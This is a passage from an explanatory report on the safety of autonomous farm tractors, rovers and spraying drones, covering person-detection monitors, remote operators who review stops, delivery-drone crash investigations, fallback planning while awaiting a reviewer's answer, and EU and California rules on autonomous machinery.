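The system would need major changes for a farm. It allows landing spots with people in them because a parachute is expected to soften the impact enough. A spraying drone 3 metres up has no room for a parachute to open, and it can weigh 175 kg, so avoiding people would have to be the top priority. The camera also sees only a small patch of ground from that height, so an operator would do better to choose several landing spots before the flight and have the drone check them for people.

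### Flight tests of a design-domain monitor

The German Aerospace Center has tested that kind of check in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a six-rotor drone over mannequins at an airfield to imitate an air taxi checking that nobody is on its landing pad. A neural network searched the camera images for people. A monitor marked its results as untrustworthy when the drone left the network's operational design domain, which covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

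The team made twelve flights. On several of them, they deliberately broke these limits by flying as low as 10 metres or as high as 80, flying at up to 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled a random sample of 587 images by hand.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51% | 74% |
| Images inside the design domain | 87% | 96% |

These simple limits clearly separated the images on which the network worked well from those on which it didn't. The size of the gap in performance depends partly on how often the team chose to fly outside the limits. The monitor doesn't improve the detector, which missed 13% of the mannequins even inside the domain. The detector may have found some of these but placed the box inaccurately, since the researchers counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one well enough.

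The limits also rule out using this monitor during spraying. Drone Ag keeps its drones below 15 metres while they spray, so the monitor would reject every image from a normal pass. A farm version would need a network trained on pictures taken from a few metres up, where leaves hide more of a person and propeller downwash keeps the crop moving.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the amount of edges fell from at least 0.1 in the normal images to 0.01 or less, so a check on edges would have caught every taped image. A thin film of spray is a harder test, since it might blur the picture enough to hide a person without reducing the edges nearly as much. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test what the drone should do after a warning.

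### What investigators have found after collisions

In October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to the NTSB's factual account, as copied on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), Amazon's ground crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. On the morning of the crashes, they scanned at about 6:58 and found none. The crane's crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49 in calm, clear weather. The crane operator was still assessing the damage when the second drone arrived. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire.

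AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon was confident its drones and their technology were not at fault, and that it said it would change its procedures to account for moving obstacles. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon planned to restart deliveries two days after the collisions. If Amazon is right about the technology, its drones were not meant to avoid a crane boom on their own, even in perfect visibility. The NTSB's account gives no probable cause and doesn't discuss why the drones' sensors failed to prevent the collisions.

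Farm operators generally protect their drones from wires by finding the wires before a flight and marking them on a map. This works well for power lines, which stay in place for decades, but not for anything that goes up after the survey, such as a raised grain auger, a crane at a new barn or a temporary cable.

Rain caused two earlier MK30 crashes, during tests in Oregon in December 2024. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that the drones' lidar registered rain as the ground, so they shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up. The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. Because a drone that shuts off its motors in the air will fall, it should need more than one kind of evidence that it has landed before it does so. Spray and dust can reflect lidar too, although a spraying drone's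 own mist is mostly below it.

In the most recent case, an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a garage in a suburb of Detroit in November 2026 (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). The NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

Delivery drones fly higher than sprayers, over towns, and carry less weight, so these crashes can't be used to estimate how often a spraying drone hits a wire. The experiments don't help either, since they used simulated boxes, city photographs and mannequins on an airfield. An estimate would need records of farm drones' wire strikes and flight hours, as well as controlled flights at wires of known thickness and angle, with spray on the sensors. Until operators have such figures, they have little basis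 for trusting obstacle sensing much around wires, and Drone Ag's reliance on planning and an alert pilot looks sensible.

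## What can a remote human operator be relied on to do?

When a robot stops for something it can't identify, a person often has to decide what happens next. That person is usually a *remote operator*, someone away from the machine who reviews its alarms, authorises restarts or takes control. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a general move from one operator per robot to supervision by exception, in which people deal only with the robots that need help. John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* promotes this to farmers as one person managing several machines.

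A remote operator could be asked to catch a danger the robot has missed, to decide what it should do after it has stopped, or to drive it out of trouble. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses experts' accounts to set out the steps for the last two jobs. In both, the operator waits for the vehicle to notify them before assessing the situation. But a robot that has missed a person sends no notification, so an operator can catch that mistake only by watching constantly.

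### Catching a danger the robot has missed

Even an operator who never looks away will react later than the robot's own software. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports that on a 4G network, signals took about 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the operator and 100 milliseconds back. If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice a person and react, the brakes come on about 1.9 seconds after the person enters the camera's view.

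The table below applies this to the hypothetical tractor from the section on speed, which drives at 12 mph and brakes at 2 m/s². The last row is for an operator who is busy with something else for the first four seconds and then needs the same 1.5 seconds to notice and react. Four seconds is the shortest warning in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study in which 37 drivers had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over from an automated car.

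| Who notices the person | Delay before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| The tractor's software | 1.0 s | 12.6 m |
| An operator watching the screen | 1.9 s | 17.4 m |
| An operator who looks up after 4 s | 5.9 s | 38.8 m |

Deere's cameras have a perception range of 24 metres, so the attentive operator could just about stop the tractor in time, but the distracted one could not. The drivers in the simulator also had the advantage of a countdown alerting them that they were needed.

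In practice, there may be nobody watching. AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) quotes a Deere manager who suggests that farmers can drive the combine or sleep through the night while the tractor works. Kramer (2026) interviewed Tyler Zima, who manages autonomy products at the Deere dealer RDO Equipment, for *What We’ve Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*. Zima thinks a farmer who has to sit looking at a phone might as well be in the cab.

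Having a remote operator watch the robot would help less than it seems. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone, although she was sitting in the car with a brake pedal and no network delay. A developer who counts on remote operators to notice people the detector misses needs to show that they can do so after several uneventful hours, and without that evidence it is safer to assume that they will notice none.

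### How John Deere reviews a stop

Once the robot is standing still, the operator no longer has to beat the stopping distance, and a few seconds of network delay hardly matter. John Deere's review process is the best-documented example on farms. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) describes how it originally worked:

1. A neural network finds an unknown object within about 10 metres of the tractor, and the tractor stops.
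2. The tractor sends its images to the cloud.
3. Several people review the images independently.
4. If they all judge the stop to be a false alarm, they restart the tractor. The process takes about 23 seconds.
5. If something really is there, the farmer receives a notification. The farmer can send the tractor around the object, leaving a small part of the field unworked, or go and move it.

In 2023 Deere bought SparkAI, a start-up whose reviewers it had already used for a few years. *John Deere acquires SparkAI's human-in-the-loop tech* (Crowe, 2023) reports that SparkAI combines the judgements of several trained people with the output of its own software and sends the result to the tractor. Its staff don't drive the tractor, which makes the final decision using their answer and its other information. *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (Miller) adds that the reviewers can clear a false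 alarm without telling the farmer at the time. The farmer gets a report of the stops at the end of the job.

By January 2026, the process had the same outline but more specific rules. Zima told Kramer that Deere's tractors respond to a stop in one of three ways:

- If dust has blocked the cameras, the tractor waits for it to clear and restarts by itself.
- If there is an object in the way, the tractor sends five pictures to reviewers at Deere's subsidiary Blue River. They either approve a route around it or call for the farmer.
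- If the obstacle is a person or vehicle, somebody has to come back to the field before the tractor can continue.

Zima doesn't mention the 23 seconds or the unanimous vote, so they may not describe the current system. It is also unclear how reviewers and farmers now share the decision about detours. Zima says the reviewers give the go-ahead, but AgriNews reports that farmers can tell the tractor to go around an obstacle, and John Deere says farmers receive obstacle alerts and live video on their phones.

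Requiring a visit after the tractor detects a person is sensible, but the rule works only if the tractor or a reviewer recognises the person. If a worker lying under a tarpaulin looks like an abandoned tarpaulin, the stop counts as one caused by an object, and the reviewers may approve a detour.

### How other makers do it

Sabanto, an American company that automates tractors, has a single operator decide whether to restart a stopped tractor. According to Sabanto's *Warning*, two infrared sensors on the front of the tractor detect obstacles in three zones at different distances. Someone used to have to visit the field after a stop. Sabanto's *Obstacle Detection Override* describes a feature, now in beta testing, that lets an operator check live video from the front camera and restart the tractor remotely.

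| | John Deere, as described in January 2026 | Sabanto's beta feature |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the decision | Five pictures | Live video from the front camera |
| Who can clear a false alarm | Blue River's reviewers | One operator |
| After a stop for a person | Somebody must return to the field | The operator may restart remotely once the person has moved away |

Sabanto tells operators not to restart the tractor if they can't see the whole scene clearly or have any doubt about safety. The confirmation button works only while the video is running. An operator who presses it accepts responsibility for telling the tractor that it is safe to proceed, and the system records who that was. Assigning and recording responsibility helps establish who made a mistake, but it doesn't make the image clearer.

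Carbon Robotics has its own trained staff monitor autonomous tractors from a remote centre and deal with stops for things such as coyotes and irrigation pipes, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* (2025). The tractors also have radar and bumper bars, so they don't depend only on cameras or the people watching them.

### Restarting when somebody is still there

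A remote reviewer can tell a robot to leave a safe state that it entered after correctly detecting a danger. This hazard doesn't arise when the robot waits for someone to visit. Suppose a tractor detects 950 of every 1,000 people in its path, and reviewers mistake 5% of those for false alarms. The system as a whole then misses about 98 people instead of 50. The same problem arises when a learned detector is allowed to cancel stops triggered by lidar.

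Requiring several reviewers to agree reduces the risk only from mistakes they make independently. In an invented example, a fleet stops 600 times a day, six of those times for real obstacles, and each reviewer wrongly clears 5% of the real obstacles.

| Who decides | Real obstacles wrongly cleared |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | One every 3 days |
| Three who must agree, with independent mistakes | One every 1,300 days |
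| The same three, if 1% of real obstacles don't show in the pictures | One every 17 days |

All three reviewers look at the same pictures, so they will all miss a worker who is hidden behind a leaf or outside the frame. A fourth or fifth reviewer would make almost no difference. A picture from another angle, or a sensor that doesn't rely on light, would help much more.

Pictures also go out of date. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 32 metres in 23 seconds, so ground that was clear when the tractor took the pictures may not be clear when it restarts. The tractor therefore has to check again just before it moves. It can do this in the version Crowe describes, because it still makes the final decision and uses the reviewers' answer as one input.

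Sabanto's override is riskier in this respect. For 60 seconds after the operator confirms, the tractor ignores any obstacles it had already detected. At 2 metres per second, it would travel 120 metres in that time. Some override of this kind is necessary, because the same branch would otherwise stop the tractor again at once. New obstacles should presumably still trigger a stop, but if the operator has mistaken a person for a branch, the tractor will ignore that person. Sabanto asks operators to keep watching for at least those 60 seconds, so it relies on them to catch a missed danger.

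A safer override would apply only to one object in one place and end once the tractor has passed it. It would also leave any bumper fully active and warn people nearby in time for them to move. Zima describes a similar warning from Deere's tractor, which sounds its horn and flashes its lights before starting a job.

### How many robots can one person handle?

Makers like having remote operators review stops because it takes little time per robot. If 20 robots each stop three times an hour and each review takes 23 seconds, the reviews take 20 × 3 × 23 = 1,380 seconds, or 23 minutes of every hour. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses a similar calculation for robots that learn to handle objects. It estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate is based on trials with one robot, and the paper warns that an average does not limit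 how many alerts can occur at once or how long robots may wait.

If stops come at random and every review takes s seconds, the average wait before a review begins is

W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy.

| Robots | Minutes of review per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 3 s |
| 20 | 23 | 7 s |
| 40 | 46 | 38 s |
| 50 | 57.5 | over 4 minutes |

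At 53 robots, stops arrive faster than one person can review them, so the queue grows without limit. Waits become a problem with far fewer robots.

Real stops also cluster, because one gust can blow dust or crop debris in front of every tractor in the area. Reichenberger (2025), in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*, reports that blown debris stops Deere's tractors often enough for farmers to change the direction in which they work a field. If ten robots stop at once, the last one waits almost three and a half minutes before anyone looks at its pictures, so the reviewer has a reason to hurry.

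If three people reviewed each stop, the 20 robots would need up to 69 minutes of staff time an hour, more than one person can provide. The true figure would be lower, because Deere's 23 seconds covered the whole process, including time when nobody was looking at pictures.

Dividing the work between people can also help. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve indoor robots. One person's only job is to take control of robots that need help. The other stays near the robots, resets them and decides which ones need a takeover. The person on site can see things that the cameras don't show, which may be the most useful feature to copy on a farm. But watching twelve robots would be much harder if they were in separate fields rather than one room.

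### Why frequent false alarms make reviewers less careful

If 99 of every 100 stops are false alarms, a reviewer who approves every restart without looking is right 99% of the time. The wrong approvals may go unnoticed for weeks, while the delays from being cautious are obvious immediately.

Even a careful reviewer will interpret the same picture differently when real obstacles are rare. Suppose a dark shape in the crop is five times as likely to appear in a picture of a person as in a picture of a false alarm. If half of all stops involve people, a picture with the shape has an 83% chance of showing a person. If one stop in 100 does, the chance is about 5%. The reviewer would then be right that the shape is probably a shadow, but clearing the robot to restart would still mean driving at a person about once in every 21 such cases. Asking reviewers what the object most likely is will therefore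 produce the wrong decisions. They need a rule based on the harm a mistake could do, such as refusing a restart unless they can see the ground clearly.

Experiments on visual search have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The public accounts of Deere's process give no error rate, so it is unknown how strongly this affects tractor reviewers. A company could measure the rate by mixing in old pictures known to contain people, as airports do with fake weapons in baggage scans. Reviewers would then also see obstacles more often.

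The better remedy is fewer false alarms. Zima recalls that in 2024 the tractors stopped for many things they probably shouldn't have, and says they improved greatly by the autumn of 2025. According to Miller, Deere had earlier stopped birds from halting the tractors by creating an image category called "floaters" and programming the tractor to keep going when it detects one. This spares the reviewers many pointless pictures, but it also means no human checks whether a "floater" really is a bird.

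### Helping a stuck robot

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck, and the participant could intervene once by giving it a new point to drive to. The 11 novices intervened earlier, while the 11 people with moderate experience and the five experts tended to give the robot more time to solve the problem by itself.

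That patience saves effort when a robot is stuck against a rock, but it would be dangerous if the robot were moving towards a person. The experiment tested only the first situation. Its statistical analysis also treats the 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four, which probably makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices ignored a robot's own estimates of how well it could do a task. Giving an untrained farmer a confidence score along with the picture may therefore achieve little.

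Delay affects remote driving more than it affects reviewing pictures. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, with added delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds. The 4G connection described above reaches that limit in a single round trip, even if no data is lost.

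A slow enough robot can still tolerate a 400-millisecond delay, since at half a metre per second it travels only 20 cm in that time. Remote driving is therefore reasonable for backing a rover out of a rut at a crawl, provided the rover's own obstacle protection stays on. An operator who has to turn that protection off to get the rover moving should go to the field instead.

### Staying safe while waiting for an answer

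A drone can't hover for long while it waits for an answer, and a tractor that stops for every doubtful object loses a lot of time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a method that lets a robot keep moving while it waits, without giving up its safe options.

AESOP uses a fast detector to detect anomalies and a slow reasoner to assess whether they matter. The slow reasoner in the paper is a large language model, but the same logic applies to a human reviewer.

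1. Before deployment, engineers choose safe regions that the robot can head for, such as an open field where a drone can land.
2. During normal flight, the drone plans its route together with a path to at least one of these regions. It makes a move only if a safe path will still exist afterwards.
3. The fast detector compares a description of the scene with those from earlier, uneventful flights, and raises an alarm if nothing similar is on record.
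4. The drone then consults the slow reasoner, which may take up to K time steps to answer. Until the answer comes, the drone moves only in ways that keep all the fallback options it had at the alarm.
5. The reasoner tells the drone either to carry on or to go to one of the safe regions.

To keep the options open, the planner requires all the fallback paths to start with the same commands. If uᵢ(k) is the command for step k on the path to region i, then

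uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k)

for every pair of regions i and j, during the K steps of waiting. The paths separate only after the answer arrives. In practice this usually makes the robot slow down.

A tractor could use the same idea with a human reviewer. Suppose it detects an object 20 metres ahead and can choose between stopping and steering around it until it is 6 metres away. It can travel 14 metres while it waits for an answer. If the answer takes 1.5 seconds, the tractor barely has to slow down, but if it takes 23 seconds, the average speed can't exceed 0.6 metres per second. At that speed, stopping is simpler and adds little time.

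Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot always has at least one fallback and that, within a fixed time, it reaches the region the reasoner chooses. The proof assumes that the robot starts with a feasible plan, that its motion model is accurate and that the reasoner's answer arrives within K steps. It doesn't show that the answer is right. In a test on written descriptions of hazards to an air taxi, the most accurate language model dismissed 11% of the dangerous ones.

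In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always reached the region the reasoner chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the reasoner's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a fallback only after confirming the danger succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed that an answer would take at most 1.5 seconds, but when the researchers timed language models queried from real drone hardware, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, and a faster, less accurate model took 3 seconds.

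Language models have improved greatly since then. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, report that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 can now issue low-level commands to robots directly. A current model would probably judge hazards far better than GPT-4 did, and it could review every stop without lapses caused by boredom. But Dong and colleagues list latency among the field's open problems. A model given the same five pictures as a human reviewer also can't detect the worker behind the leaf.

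The robot also needs a plan for when the operator doesn't answer, which Sinha and colleagues leave for future work. A tractor can stay where it is by default. The fully loaded drone in the previous section could hover for about 140 seconds on half a battery, which is less time than it might spend in a queue behind nine other robots. It would have to start towards a landing spot before the 140 seconds ran out, even without an answer.

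### When the connection drops

Farm robots often work where the signal is poor. *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (FarmingUK, December 2026) covers a report in which the technology company Hexagon warns that machines need to keep operating safely when the connection fails. Just 17% of farmers report a reliable mobile signal across their farms, according to an earlier story linked from the article. Satellite links can fill many of the gaps. Deere's kit includes a Starlink connection, and Carbon Robotics also uses satellites.

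A link can have a low average delay and still be unreliable. Bokern (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, tested remote ship control over mobile networks in a harbour. The delays were mostly within the required limits, but lost data interrupted the video and sometimes broke the connection. The signal was worse near dry docks and cranes. A farm robot could have similar trouble behind a metal grain store.

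How a robot should respond to a lost connection depends on its operator's role. If the operator only reviews stops, the robot can keep working offline, because its own sensors and brakes still protect anyone in its path. It needs the connection only after it has stopped, when it can wait safely. If safety depends on the operator noticing dangers the robot misses, the robot has to stop whenever the video freezes. On a farm with patchy coverage, the robot would stop all day, which is another reason not to rely on an operator to catch missed dangers.

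If the connection drops during remote driving, nobody is steering the moving robot, and it usually brakes to a halt, which can be dangerous on a road. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that braked as soon as it lost its connection, with a human driver behind it. When the following driver took 2.5 seconds to react, up to 86% of the runs ended in a collision. The researchers had selected the traffic situations beforehand, so this isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. A tractor working alone in a field rarely has anything close behind it, and Deere's system still needs a person to drive between fields.

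Delayed commands are dangerous too. An operator might see clear ground and approve a restart just as the connection fails. If the network delivers the command half a minute later, somebody may have walked up to the tractor. The robot should therefore discard any approval more than a few seconds old and ask again.

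## What do laws and standards require?

In California, a driverless tractor may not work in a field while farmworkers are nearby, no matter how well it detects people. The European Union has no such ban, but from 20 January 2027 it will require many farm robots to work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and animals, or both. Neither law sets a limit on how many people a detector may miss.

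Engineers look for such limits in standards, which are voluntary. A maker may show in some other way that its machine is safe, but following a standard is usually easier. In the EU, regulators presume that a machine built to a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has officially listed for the purpose, meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The main binding rules in December 2026 are these:

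| Machine | Main law | What it means for obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Weeding rover in the EU | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC, then Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 from 20 January 2027 | The new regulation requires a protected zone, obstacle detection or both |
| Type-approved tractor in the EU | Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 | The machinery rules cover only machinery mounted on the tractor |
| Ground robot in California | Title 8, section 3441(b) | An operator must be at the controls if workers are present |
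| Spraying drone in the EU | Regulation (EU) 2019/947 | Depends on a risk assessment of the flight |
| Spraying drone in the US | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Parts 107 and 137, usually with an exemption | The pilot is responsible for watching the drone and its surroundings |

U.S. federal workplace rules have no equivalent of California's operator requirement, as Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, noted when it evaluated a petition to change the rule.

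### How a safety function gets its grade

ISO 18497 is the international standard written specifically for automated farm machines. The four parts of the 2024 edition cover design principles and vocabulary, obstacle protection, the zones where autonomous machines operate, and verification. This edition replaced the 2018 one, which Cal/OSHA described as performance-based, meaning it set goals and left the choice of sensor to the maker.

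Its vocabulary separates partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. Fraunhofer IESE's *Making agriculture sustainable with AI and autonomous systems*, a white paper from a German software-engineering institute, points out that these categories, as drafted, describe how much a human is involved but not how complicated the surroundings are. A rover would get the same label on bare soil as in head-high maize, although it is far harder to make safe in the maize.

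Two older standards deal with how reliably a control system must work. ISO 13849 covers machinery in general, and ISO 25119 covers tractors and farm machines. Under ISO 13849, an engineer chooses the required performance level for each safety function by answering three questions. How badly could someone be hurt? How often, or for how long, are people exposed? Could they get out of the way? For injuries that are serious or fatal, the answers lead to these levels:

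| Exposure | Could the person avoid harm? | Required level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or brief | Sometimes | c | Fewer than 3 per million hours |
| Rare or brief | Hardly ever | d | Fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Frequent or long | Sometimes | d | Fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Frequent or long | Hardly ever | e | Fewer than 1 per 10 million hours |

A two-tonne rover can kill, and a person lying in the crop can't get out of its way. The function that stops the rover for a person needs level d if people rarely enter the field and level e if they are often there. Jamie Bell's requirements for his orchard robot rose by the same step between supervised trials and commercial use.

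ISO 25119 works in a similar way, with levels that also run from a to e. The level depends partly on whether the driver or anyone else could control the situation in time. A driverless machine has nobody at the controls, so whether the situation can be controlled depends on the person in its path.

The engineer must then show that the design reaches the required level. For hardware, this means estimating how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously, what share of faults the self-tests catch, and whether one event could disable two channels at once. A stop circuit might use two relays in series, so that the robot still stops if the contacts of one weld shut. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards rely on a disciplined process in which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

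### Why a neural network fits these methods badly

A learned detector can miss a kneeling worker even when the processor works correctly and the program runs exactly as written, so hardware failure rates don't measure how often such misses occur. Nobody can trace the requirement "detect kneeling people" to particular numbers inside the network either.

Even if misses are counted as failures anyway, the gap is large. Suppose a rover meets a person in its path once every 100 hours and its detector misses 5% of these people. It would miss 500 people per million hours, while level d allows fewer than one failure in that time. To reach level d, the detector would have to miss fewer than one person in 10,000. These inputs are invented, but with a 5% miss rate, the rover would have to meet people implausibly rarely to reach level d.

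According to Fraunhofer IESE, while a driver watches the field, engineers only have to make sure that simple functions such as braking don't fail. Without a driver, they can either arrange the site so that the danger can't arise, for example with a fence and a gate that stops every machine when it opens, or make the machine recognise danger itself. Fences are often too expensive for open fields, so recognition becomes part of the safety function.

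The white paper favours a German guide, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, which adds "uncertainty-related" failures to the usual two classes, random hardware faults and systematic design errors. The guide suggests that engineers might eventually assign a learned component its own failure rate, λ_AI, which would change with the situation. An "uncertainty wrapper" around the network estimates the chance of a particular failure from the quality of the input and how well the surroundings match the conditions the developers had in mind. Outside the operational design domain, the wrapper sets the uncertainty to 100%.

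For a person detector, such a wrapper might estimate the chance of a miss at 3% in dry daylight and 12% in drizzle, so the robot could slow down in drizzle. But these estimates, like those of other learned monitors, are reliable only in conditions that the data covered.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in 2024, starts from what the AI does and how well engineers understand the technology. AI may carry out a safety function itself, affect one indirectly, or have no effect because engineers have isolated it. If a person were lying below the Grillon's lidar beam, the rover's camera would be carrying out the safety function. A network that only picked the route would have much less influence if an independent lidar could always stop the rover.

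The report also sorts technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first, the second needs extra methods, and no known methods are enough for the third. A typical person detector probably belongs in the second class, where the extra methods include testing properties such as robustness and having a conventional component supervise the detector. A technical report contains only guidance, so no one can certify a detector against it. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to turn the guidance into requirements. An assessor would still need evidence of how often the detector misses people.

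### Europe's new machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Until then the directive, which doesn't use the word "autonomous", remains in force. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market before that date, so robots built to the directive will be in fields for years.

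The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must meet at least one of two conditions, and both if the maker's risk assessment shows that they are necessary:

- It works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge.
- It has devices that detect any person, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a danger.

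A geofence alone wouldn't satisfy the first condition, so most field robots will need detection. The wording covers "any human", including a person lying below the beam of a lidar mounted at 80 cm, but it sets no detection distance or permitted miss rate.

If no available sensor can find that person, the maker may be unable to meet the objectives of the regulation's mandatory requirements. The regulation allows for this, but the machine must still come as close to those objectives as the state of the art permits. Makers must first remove hazards through the design itself where they can, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A maker who can't detect people in tall maize should therefore expect questions about why the machine isn't lighter or slower.

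### What a supervisor may do

The regulation calls the person who oversees such a machine remotely a *supervisor*. The supervisor may order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The system may accept these orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and while the protective devices are working. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when it is following the supervisor's orders.

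That last rule is sensible because it prevents a maker from filling a gap in detection by promising that somebody will be watching. The regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits the evidence that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

Some American practices would be hard to defend under these rules. For 60 seconds after a remote restart, Sabanto's tractor ignores obstacles it had already detected, so it is doubtful that its protective devices are fully working. John Deere's reviewers judge a stop from five pictures, which may not give them the "complete and accurate view" that the regulation requires. The list of permitted orders doesn't include approving a detour, although a manufacturer could argue that the supervisor only restarts the machine and the machine chooses its own way around the obstacle.

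Poor mobile coverage is another difficulty, because the machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. If a lost connection makes that function inactive, a robot would have to stop in every dead spot. But the regulation describes supervision as "non permanent" and requires it only "where relevant", and *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, calls having a supervisor a possibility. A robot that works safely offline and needs a person only after it stops seems consistent with the rule's purpose, although the wording could be read more strictly.

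### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation has stricter procedures for safety systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the European Parliament's summary, an independent third party, called a *notified body*, must assess these systems. Makers of most other machines may assess their own.

Developers train most learned detectors, then freeze the network's weights and install the same copy on every robot, so the detectors don't learn in the field. The regulation never defines "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers such detectors. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, writes that it covers far more than many technologists might assume.

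There are good arguments both for and against treating a frozen network as evolving. In ordinary English, a network that never changes doesn't evolve. The regulation also requires makers to assess hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" after sale and refers to a machine's "learning phase", which suggests that the drafters had continued learning in mind. On the other hand, two grounds for putting a category on the list for compulsory third-party assessment are uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks and a lack of harmonised standards. Both apply equally to a frozen person detector and one that keeps learning.

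How much this matters depends on how the detector reaches the market.

| | Keeps learning after sale | Frozen before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards or official specifications cover all the relevant requirements |
| Built into the maker's own robot | Notified body, for that system only | Self-assessment on the narrow reading, notified body on the broad one |

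Devices that detect people are on a second list, which explains the top right-hand entry. Without a harmonised standard for learned detectors, makers of these devices will probably need a notified body anyway. The dispute therefore matters mainly to robot makers who build their own detectors. Until the European Commission or a court settles it, the cautious course is to plan for an outside assessment, because discovering after launch that one is required would cost far more.

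A detector that keeps learning faces further limits. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and the machine may not act outside its defined task and space. The machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data available for a year. All machines need a log, going back five years, of safety software versions uploaded after sale, so an accident investigator could at least find out which version of the detector was running.

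### Where the AI Act now fits

A camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person could have come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act, which has separate requirements for "high-risk" systems. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and removes most of this overlap. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission on workplace safety standards, gives the same date for when the AI Act's own rules on AI embedded in products start to apply.

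From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a learned detector on a rover must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements, but not the AI Act's more detailed ones. Makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standard on AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation.

### California's operator rule

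California's 1977 rule, written without robots in mind, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, regulators wanted to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors.

Monarch Tractor, a Californian company, petitioned the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which sets the state's workplace safety rules, to allow driverless operation under safety guidelines. The board's *Proposed Petition Decision* records Cal/OSHA's reply that the rule was clear and covered self-driving tractors. The board rejected the petition by four votes to three in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, several members objected that Monarch's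 year-long trial had left out farmworker unions and labour groups.

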